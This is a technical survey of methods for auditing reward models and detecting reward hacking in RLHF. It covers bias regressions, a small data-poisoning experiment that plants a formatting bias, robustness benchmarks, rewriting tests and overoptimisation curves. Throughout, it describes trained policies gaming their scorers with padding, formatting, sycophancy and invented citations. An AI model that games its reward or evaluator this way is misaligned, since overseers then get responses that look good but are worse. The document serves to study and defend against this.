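When two responses differ only in bold text, even a tiny bonus for bold decides every pair, so ArmoRM's 98% doesn't show that bold text could outweigh a factual error. To show that, an auditor would need to compare the score gap from bold text with the gap between a good answer and a bad one. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 chose a worse answer with better formatting, but they don't report how often this happened.

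Very little data can bias a reward model toward formatted responses. Zhang and colleagues removed formatted responses from part of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. When pairs favoring bold text made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model chose bold text 88% of the time, up from 57.5%. With the same proportion of pairs favoring lists, it chose lists 77.5% of the time, up from 51%.

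This may explain FsfairX's results. In its training data, bold text appears in 2.40% of preferred responses and 1.74% of rejected ones. The difference of 0.66 percentage points is about the size of the one Zhang and colleagues planted, and is small enough that most auditors would probably dismiss it.

### Finding features that nobody listed

A regression can test only the features included in it. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to find the spoiler features, and several newer methods try to provide one.

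*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) analyzes a reward model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. There were too many features to inspect by hand, so GPT-4o named each one from the texts that activated it. The researchers then sorted the features by whether they became more or less active in responses that people preferred. One feature responds to calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another to privacy, respect and responsible communication. This method doesn't need a predefined list of features, but the sorting is still based on correlation, and the names are GPT-4o's guesses.

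*RewardExplainer* (2026) also checks whether its explanations are right. It infers candidate biases from how a reward model's preferences change when the text changes, and aims for descriptions more specific than "length" or "confidence". GPT-4o then rewrote rejected responses to include the suspected feature without making them any better, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the rewritten responses. All three reward models tested improved on two bias benchmarks, and by more than with the same amount of ordinary preference data. If a feature had no influence on the score, training against it should not have helped more than ordinary data.

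Audits still find biases in reward models despite better data and larger models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found a preference for the style of particular language models and an effect of answer order, two biases that a hand-made list could easily miss.

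Which bias matters also depends on the prompts. *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses which attributes to correct from a fixed list, and repeats the choice for each new dataset. An audit on HH-RLHF may therefore be of little use for a policy that will train on coding questions.

### From a coefficient to a hack

An eloquence bonus of 0.81 points isn't a flaw if people like clear writing. Eloquent answers may also tend to be correct, in which case the regression may attribute to eloquence a bonus that is due to correctness. Holding other features constant helps only if they are on the list and GPT-4 can judge them, and correctness is often the hardest to judge.

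When two features nearly always occur together, the regression has few pairs from which to tell their effects apart, and adding more features makes this more likely. Revel and colleagues dropped features that the other features predicted too well. Sharma and colleagues combined two measures of agreement with the user, one for stated beliefs and one for implied beliefs, because the separate estimates were unreliable.

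An auditor could regress human choices and reward model score gaps on the same features of the same pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both sets of coefficients are in the same units. If eloquence has a coefficient of 0.2 for people and 0.8 for the reward model, the reward model is exaggerating people's preference for eloquence. SEAL and Sharma and colleagues each ran one of these regressions on HH-RLHF, but they used different features and labels, so their results can't be combined. Even the full comparison would miss cases where the annotators themselves were misled. Changing one feature of a response and measuring the change in score is a more direct test of what the reward model responds to.

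A reward model's bias can have little effect on training. Singhal and colleagues trained policies against their reward models, grouped the outputs by length, and measured how much of the gain in reward remained among outputs of similar length. On WebGPT only 2% remained, so nearly all of the gain came from longer outputs. On Stack 53% remained, even though longer answers win more often in the Stack data than in WebGPT's. This is partly because the reference model's Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to exploit the bias.

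Sharma and colleagues give a similar example for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When they used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses (best-of-n sampling), two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. The preference model rewarded agreement, but other features affected its scores more on these prompts. Some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, however. No audit of fixed pairs could have predicted that the same preference model would have different effects under the two kinds of optimisation.

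### Accuracy benchmarks

Another kind of audit counts how often the better response gets the higher score, without analysing features. The best-known early benchmark, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs set working code against code with a bug, and others test whether the reward model favours a refusal when one is appropriate. *RM-Bench* (2024) focuses on subtle differences in content and on misleading style. It reports that even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the worse response.

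*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduces a much larger set, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. The set includes human preferences from a wide range of people, and the researchers checked its measures against policies they trained with the reward models.

MRMBench tests reward models without using preference pairs. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier on its final internal representation, the vector from which it computes the score. The classifier predicts human labels for one quality at a time: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. If the classifier succeeds, the reward model has represented that quality, though the model's score may not depend on it. Some of the tasks may be too easy. Five of the 16 models reach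 exactly 90.9% on the easier complexity task, which suggests their classifiers just learned to give the most common label.

Studies disagree about whether a reward model's scores on these audits predict the performance of a policy trained with it. *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation with policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation, and similarly accurate reward models produced quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

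The choice of reward models probably explains some of the disagreement. A benchmark can easily separate good reward models from terrible ones and still fail to rank the good ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists benchmark scores beside the results of policies trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Among six reward models built from the Tulu family and trained on suitable prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7 but the policies' results only from 59.5 to 60.4, so the benchmark was almost no help in choosing among the six.

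Wang and colleagues report the most encouraging result, for MRMBench, whose probing accuracy correlated above 0.8 with policies' win rates on all six qualities. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs. More data should improve both the probing accuracy and the policy, so almost any sensible measure would correlate with win rates here. A stricter test would compare reward models trained on equal amounts of data.

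There are also good reasons to expect a weak link between accuracy on fixed pairs and performance after training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, which may look nothing like the benchmark. For example, *RewardBench 2* found that reward models that came from a different model family than the policy, or were trained on different prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but did worse in PPO. Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses the model already produces, whereas PPO can train the policy to produce new kinds of responses.

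Accuracy also does not depend on the size of the score gap. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty lets the policy drift further towards whatever the reward model gets wrong. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy on every benchmark but different risks of overoptimisation.

Most of these comparisons don't measure overoptimisation, because they record only how good the policy was at the end. A mediocre final result could come from a policy that never improved or from one that improved and then collapsed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* did consider overoptimisation, and concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect it.

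### Equal accuracy, different policies

Miao and colleagues trained a standard reward model and InfoRM on HH-RLHF. InfoRM compresses its internal representation to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They tested both on Anthropic-Helpful, the test set for the helpful half of HH-RLHF. With Llama2-7B as the base, the standard model ordered 73.62% of pairs correctly and InfoRM 73.72%, a difference of two pairs in every 2,000.

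They then trained a policy on each reward model, without a KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results on the same kind of prompt. InfoRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9%. The pattern held with three other base models:

| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful accuracy, standard / InfoRM | RewardBench accuracy, standard / InfoRM | InfoRM policy's wins / ties / losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
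| Llama2-7B | 73.62% / 73.72% | 64.90% / 68.70% | 58.5% / 27.6% / 13.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 73.36% / 73.57% | 68.93% / 71.17% | 40.5% / 39.4% / 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.70% / 73.60% | 70.00% / 72.10% | 75.5% / 15.9% / 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.70% / 74.40% | 77.30% / 78.50% | 71.1% / 15.5% / 13.4% |

With Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM was slightly less accurate on Anthropic-Helpful, but the policies trained with it won by the widest margins. Accuracy on pairs like the training data did not help in choosing a reward model in these cases.

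RewardBench did better because its pairs come from a different source. InfoRM scored higher on it with all four base models, so the benchmark ranked the reward models correctly each time. However, the size of the score gap did not show how much the choice of reward model mattered. The smallest gap, 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, accompanied the second-largest difference between policies.

GPT-4's formatting preferences could have affected these win rates, but the failures were obvious. The policy trained on Miao and colleagues' standard reward model, for example, refused to describe a chinchilla. In *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, responses from a policy trained on a standard reward model moved sharply away from the reference model's between training steps 600 and 700. The reward model was fixed throughout, so its accuracy on any set of pairs was the same before and after the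 shift.

The training method also affects how well a policy performs. On prompts from the harmless half, InfoRM's Llama2-7B policy beat the standard policy by 63.6% to 7.6%. When Miao and colleagues added a KL penalty to the standard policy's training, InfoRM's policy won by only 34.9% to 28.4%. Both standard policies were trained on the same reward model, which had 72.26% accuracy on the harmless test set.

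## Tests that rewrite a response and watch the score

A rewriting test changes one property of a response, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and compares the reward model's scores before and after. The score should stay about the same after an irrelevant change, such as a paraphrase, and move in the right direction after a relevant one, such as falling when a factual error is added. Unlike a feature regression, the test doesn't depend on which features occur together in a preference dataset.

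### A worked example

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and a reward model gives these (invented) scores:

| Response | Score |
|---|---:|
| "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | 2.0 |
| The same fact, restated over three sentences | 2.9 |
| "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level." | 1.8 |

Padding raises the score by 0.9 points, and the error lowers it by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the padded answer should beat the original 71% of the time, and the original should beat the wrong answer only 55% of the time. The increase from padding might be harmless by itself, since some people like a fuller answer. But if the two effects are additive, a padded wrong answer scores 2.7, more than the short correct one.

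An auditor would repeat this test over hundreds of prompts. The average change in score isn't enough, because it would be zero for a reward model that scores half the paraphrases 2 points higher than the original and the rest 2 points lower.

### Changes that should matter

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They paired questions that look alike but need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for, and swapped the answers. The pairs came from four datasets covering technical questions, translation, summarisation and paraphrases of tweets. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B scored the right answer above the swapped one only 53.6% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 examples, chose the right answer 82.8% of the time. When the team kept the answer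 and swapped the question, the reward models were right 49.4% of the time and the humans 81.7%.

The 49.4% is less damning than it looks, because preference training compares responses to the same prompt and doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. The 53.6% is more worrying. If a reward model's score barely depends on whether an answer fits the question, a policy can use one all-purpose response everywhere. The refusals in Miao and colleagues' experiments, which were nearly identical for prompts about chinchillas and imported cars, fit this pattern. Reward models probably have this weakness because preference pairs rarely include off-topic answers, so there are few examples to train them to score such answers low.

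### Changes that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench to test ten leading reward models. Some transformations follow a template, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitate natural noise, including typos, paraphrases by Llama-3-70B, and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets code, mathematics or safety prompts.

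Few of these edits are perfectly neutral. A response wrapped in quotation marks looks slightly worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly compared rankings rather than raw scores. They usually made the same kind of change to both responses, which should leave the better one ranked higher.

In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of its benchmark score came from recognising the layout. The most accurate of the seven classifier-style reward models lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same transformations to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma and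 Qwen.

Some of the failures are debatable. One transformation adds the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the wrong one. The programs behave as before, but a reader could reasonably treat the comments as information. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge they cannot guarantee that the machine paraphrases keep the meaning, though small manual checks looked reasonable.

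They then trained a reward model with an extra penalty, α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², where ỹ is a paraphrase of response y. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the average loss of accuracy under transformation fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the unmodified pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The rest came from higher accuracy on the transformed pairs, which rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. Although the penalty used only paraphrases, the model also became more robust to the other transformations.

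### When the rewriter changes too much

Language models usually write the rewrites, and they tend to make corrections they weren't asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o cut the opening words but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. If the spelling corrections are ignored, the result suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

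Their correction is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them removes the effect of the typos:

effect of an attribute = r(attribute removed, then restored) − r(attribute removed)

Here the effect is 0, as expected for an opening letter. If a response starts without the attribute, the rewrites happen in reverse order, first adding it and then removing it. To test the method, Reber and colleagues put typos only into reviews that began with a vowel and gradually increased their number. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while estimates from a single rewrite or from simple averages moved further from the true value.

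The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effects of everything else. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well. Changing length may not, because the rewriter may add a useful fact when it lengthens an answer and drop one when it shortens it. Comparing the two versions would then measure the effect of those facts along with the effect of length. Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions, and suggest checking whether an estimate changes when the attribute becomes more strongly correlated with something else in the data. That check would catch the typo problem but could miss facts that the rewriter adds every time.

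Applied to leading reward models, the method gave much smaller effects for length than a comparison of average scores did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive estimates. Singhal and colleagues found that nearly all of one policy's gain in reward came from longer outputs, but the two results need not conflict. Singhal and colleagues studied different reward models, and a policy that learns to write more also picks up other features that usually accompany length. The correlation between length and score can therefore affect training even if length alone has little effect on the score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* likewise used GPT-4o to produce rewrites and rewrites of rewrites.

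### The Evaluator Stress Test

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses rewriting to flag individual responses from a trained policy. The scores in its language experiments come from GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B acting as judges, not from a reward model trained on preference pairs. The policies are still trained to get high scores from a fixed scorer, so the same problem arises.

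The test makes five format perturbations of each response, which alter features such as bullet points and headings, and five content perturbations. Each rewrite must pass two automatic checks that it preserves the meaning. A similarity score between the two texts must exceed 0.85, and a model trained to recognise when one text follows from another must assign a probability above 0.7. The detector then computes the share of the judge's sensitivity that comes from format:

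G = Δformat / (Δformat + Δcontent + ε)

Each Δ is the drop in the judge's score after that kind of perturbation, and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. The detector flags a response if G exceeds 0.6. For example, if a score of 8 falls to 6.5 when the formatting changes and to 7.5 when the content changes, G is about 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, so the detector flags the response.

The rule has some weaknesses. Negligible drops of 0.03 and 0.01 also give a G of about 0.75 if ε is small enough. If the content changes raise the score, Δcontent is negative and G can exceed 1. The content perturbations also have to pass the meaning checks, so they probably don't include factual errors like the one in the boiling-point example. In that case, G compares the effects of layout and wording on the judge's score and barely measures the effect of correctness.

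Akter and colleagues also prove that a high G implies a minimum gap between the judge's score and true quality, provided the judge's score for the plainly formatted version is not already too low. If it is, the formatting may only raise the score to match the response's true quality.

#### What the results cover

The experiments cover four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and writing long answers with citations. Combining these with two policy sizes, two training methods and two judges gives 32 conditions. People annotated 1,200 responses, 300 per task, or fewer than 38 per condition on average.

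The headline result of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall is identical to the result for a single condition, in which an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on GPT-4's preferences wrote summaries. Comparisons covering all 1,200 responses give 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. Both results are for a combined detector, which also tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores and checks whether the reasoning is valid.

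| Detector, on all 1,200 responses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length only | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| Combined detector without the stress test | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Judge with a prompt hardened against gaming | 71.3% | 68.7% |
| Full combined detector | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| Stress test with hardened judge | 78.9% | 79.1% |

The stress test adds about 4 points to both precision and recall. Rewriting the judge's prompt gets nearly the same precision without any perturbations, and using both works best.

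Annotators found gaming in 14% to 22% of responses, depending on the condition. The false-positive rate reported with the main results is 6.2%. If only 2% of responses involved gaming, only about 21% of flags would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

#### Replies to the objections

To test whether faulty rewrites cause false alarms, Akter and colleagues varied how strictly they checked that rewrites kept the original meaning. Looser checks raised the false-positive rate to 14.8%, and stricter ones lowered it to 3.1% but cut recall to 71.3%. The usual settings still let some faulty rewrites through, since human raters considered only about 87% of a sample equivalent to the originals.

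Good formatting can also be a real improvement. The detector wrongly flagged only 3.2% of a set of legitimate improvements. Detection was harder for instruction following than for summarisation, because a useful heading and a gratuitous one can look the same.

The team tested the method on three kinds of perturbation that were not used to develop it: changing formality, reordering sentences, and adding or removing connecting words. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. However, all three are changes of style, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of hack.

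In a separate experiment, the stress test alone caught 76% of format-dependent gaming, but only 14% of confident hallucinations, 12% of sycophantic agreement and 18% of invented citations. An invented citation can earn the same credit with or without bullet points. Tracking the correlation with human scores caught 67% to 71% of these cases, but that method needs human scores. Akter and colleagues therefore claim only that the stress test detects gaming that exploits format.

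### Searching for failures nobody suspected

Every test so far begins with someone's idea of what might go wrong. REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), instead uses the reward model's own scores to search for errors. To find good answers with low scores, it starts from a policy trained to give good answers. At each step, it considers the policy's most likely next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score, with an extra term intended to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, it starts from a policy trained on reversed preference labels and picks tokens that raise the score.

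A variant counts as a failure if it is a good answer that scores below the rejected response or a bad answer that scores above the chosen response. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 judged whether variants of good answers were still good and variants of bad answers were still bad. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, REFORM found low-scoring good answers more effectively than random edits or rewrites based on a list of attributes did, and it found high-scoring bad answers about as well as they did.

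That second result matters more for reward hacking. Training pushes a policy towards high scores, so the policy can exploit bad answers that score well. Scoring a good answer badly is also an error, and may make the policy lose some useful behaviour, but the policy can't exploit it.

Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward models with corrected variants of 5% of the training pairs. Accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test examples from each dataset, the drops amount to about three and nine pairs. On average, padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters affected the retrained models less, although the models did slightly worse on capital letters alone. Pathmanathan and Huang note that REFORM finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them, and that it cannot find every failure.

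*RewardExplainer* starts with possible explanations for a score difference and tests each one in both directions, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one example, the prompt contains a statement that FM systems are used for entertainment, followed by a question about what is used for entertainment. Adding "According to the statement" to a bare answer raised the score from −1.82 to −0.62, though the phrase adds no useful information. Removing it from a longer answer lowered the score from 2.27 to 0.86.

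Even after training on the reward model's feedback, only 38% to 48% of the proposed explanations passed in both directions, so a plausible explanation from a language model still needs the rewriting test. The rewrites can also change more than intended. In another example, the rewriter was supposed to add a question about which kind of wave the user meant, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, and the deletion may account for some of that.

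The method identified six suspicious patterns from just 50 response pairs scored by one reward model. These included repeating the user's details back and adding a precise but unsupported confidence range.

### Sensitivity and exploitation

A reward model is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature changes the score. A policy exploits that sensitivity if training makes the feature more common and the score rises without a matching gain in quality. Tests that rewrite a response measure sensitivity, not exploitation. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how sensitivity affects the behaviour of a trained policy. They see studying the reward model in isolation as partly a strength, because one reward model can serve many tasks.

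The KL penalty gives a rough idea of when sensitivity turns into exploitation. Suppose responses come in two kinds, padded and plain, which differ in score by Δr. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and the penalty, then:

odds of padding after training = odds of padding before × e^(Δr/β)

In the boiling-point example Δr is 0.9. With a β of 0.1, the multiplier is e⁹, or about 8,100. How much the trained policy pads with this same reward model bias depends on how often the reference model pads. If the reference model pads one answer in 1,000, the trained policy will pad about 89% of its answers, but if the reference model pads one in a million, the trained policy will pad less than 1%.

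Some of the failures in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are therefore more dangerous than others. One transformation replaces ordinary letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. A reward model may be very sensitive to this, but most policies almost never write that way, so training has little to amplify. But many policies already put answers in a LaTeX box, so training could amplify that habit if the reward model favors it.

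The Evaluator Stress Test comes closer to measuring exploitation because it rewrites responses from trained policies. To show that training caused the dependence on format, researchers would also have to run the test on the reference model's answers to the same prompts.

Some evidence suggests that making a reward model less sensitive improves the policies trained with it. Wu and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with 64 responses to each prompt, and also fine-tuned a policy on responses chosen this way. Across their comparisons, the reward model trained on paraphrases led to better outputs than the standard one, with win rates of up to 59% as judged by Llama-3-70B. Shen and colleagues also report more useful responses from a policy trained with a more consistent reward model, and Pathmanathan and Huang report less harmful ones. But retraining a reward model changes many of its preferences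 at once, so we can't tell from these results which sensitivity a policy had been exploiting.

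## Training runs checked against a second judge

Only a training run can show whether a policy exploits a flaw in its reward model. The usual experiment is to train a policy against one judge, save copies along the way, and score their responses with a second judge not used in training. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's fall, one of the judges must be wrong about the newer responses. Researchers usually assume the first is wrong, which is reasonable only if the second is independent and more accurate.

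### Human raters and split data

People are the most direct second judge, although trained models can mislead them too. Stiennon and colleagues controlled the amount of optimisation by varying the strength of the KL penalty, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. As optimisation increased, the labellers found that the summaries improved and then got worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

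ROUGE is an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When the team used it to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50% when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. A second judge's agreement with people can drop in the same way, so it needs checking on responses from late in training.

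Rating every checkpoint by hand is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues used a held-out test instead. They split their preference pairs in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second gave lower ones. The team ran this test with policies and second reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

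Both halves came from the same crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions and chose between responses from the same models. If the first reward model has picked up a quirk of its own half, comparing it with the second can reveal this. But if the crowdworkers as a whole liked confident answers with invented links, both reward models would learn to score such answers highly, and no gap would appear. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same ways. Although a gap is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

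They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of some policies directly, and converted the results to Elo ratings. A snapshot that scores one point higher on the reward model should lead by 174 Elo points, which means winning 73% of comparisons. The policies improved a lot, but less than their reward models predicted.

### Gold reward models and the overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to measure the rise and fall precisely enough to fit a formula to it. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from Ouyang and colleagues' project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team set aside 10% of these pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning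 (mostly without a KL penalty) or best-of-n sampling.

They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. Setting the slope of R to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and R returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and R returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

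The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Policy size mattered less, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameter policies peaking at almost the same KL divergence.

A gap between the proxy and gold scores does not by itself mean that anything has gone wrong. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then also favours responses whose noise happens to be high. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the policy's responses drift away from the proxy's training data, to a range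 where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. For someone monitoring a run, the direction of the second judge's score therefore matters more than the size of the gap.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score. Using four times as much data helped considerably, but going over the same data four times made no difference. The threshold was about the same for large and small models, but the team's other internal results contradicted this finding, so the exact figure may be specific to this setup. Still, a study that trains its reward model on a few hundred pairs may see no overoptimisation because there was almost no true improvement to lose.

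The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, though the team warn that this could change with other training settings. They also point out that, because the gold model defines the truth, the experiment cannot show a policy exploiting the difference between what labellers chose and what they wanted.

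### Best-of-n with numbers

Best-of-n is the cheapest way to put a reward model under pressure, because it needs no training. It also has a KL divergence that anyone can calculate. Rank all the responses the reference model might give from 0 (lowest proxy score) to 1 (highest). A single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of n has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives:

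KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. The table applies the best-of-n formula to an invented reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = 2.5, or about n = 1,400 responses per prompt. A test that stopped at n = 16 or n = 64 would show steady improvement and miss the later decline. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, which is too many to run, so best-of-n can't show how badly this reward model might fail.

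Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n. It also uses far more KL divergence for the same gain in reward, so a KL of 10 reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Proxy reward is a better basis for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries from the two methods to be similar in quality when their average reward was the same.

Later work on best-of-n has found the same pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually worsen performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows quality rising and then falling as n grows, and reduces the problem by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual responses.

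### Later versions of the curves

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If the divergence exceeds what the logarithm of the amount of data supports, the excess brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. The benefit of extra data also grows very slowly under this rule, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

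Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while √M explained 80.3%. But log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy can't distinguish it from √log M. The results for the larger proxies favoured √log M. The team studied the height of the peak rather than the fall after it. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences or a trained policy.

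The reinforcement learning curve also fits direct alignment methods, which train the policy straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

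Collecting fresh preferences during training should delay the fall. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated such rounds with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Bai and colleagues found some human evidence for the benefit by training two policies using equal amounts of preference data. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included responses from earlier trained policies.

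### Win rates under a strong language model

Outside such simulations, most researchers ask a strong language model to compare the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, often the reference model. The share of comparisons the policy wins is its win rate. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the win rate of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on UltraFeedback and on the helpful half of HH-RLHF. They evaluated ten checkpoints in each pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the second judge.

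During PPO training on UltraFeedback, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell to almost zero. The best checkpoint won 70.5% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after correcting for length. The final checkpoint won 0.1%, and its responses were more than twice as long as the reference model's. The drop in win rate is easy to detect, but someone who looked only at the proxy reward would have kept the worst model.

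Fu and colleagues also checked when the reward model stopped being reliable. They converted its scores into the predicted chance that the policy's response would beat the reference model's. These predictions tracked the win rate until they reached about 0.8, a lead of 1.39 points, and then the win rate dropped suddenly. This threshold would have to be measured again for each reward model. In the same experiments, methods that changed how the reward model was trained produced predictions that did not track the win rate well at any stage.

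A late fall in win rate shows that the second judge rates the new responses lower than the earlier ones, but not why. Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and saw no reward hacking. They suggest that PPO's collapse came partly from instability in the network it trains alongside the policy to predict future reward. The fall is therefore evidence about the reward model and the training method together.

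A small fall in win rate between two checkpoints may be noise. The test set had at most 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Even a large fall could occur because the judge scores a new style lower, so someone still has to read the responses. Missing real reward hacking is a more worrying mistake, and the win rate won't fall at all if the policy has learned to exploit both judges.

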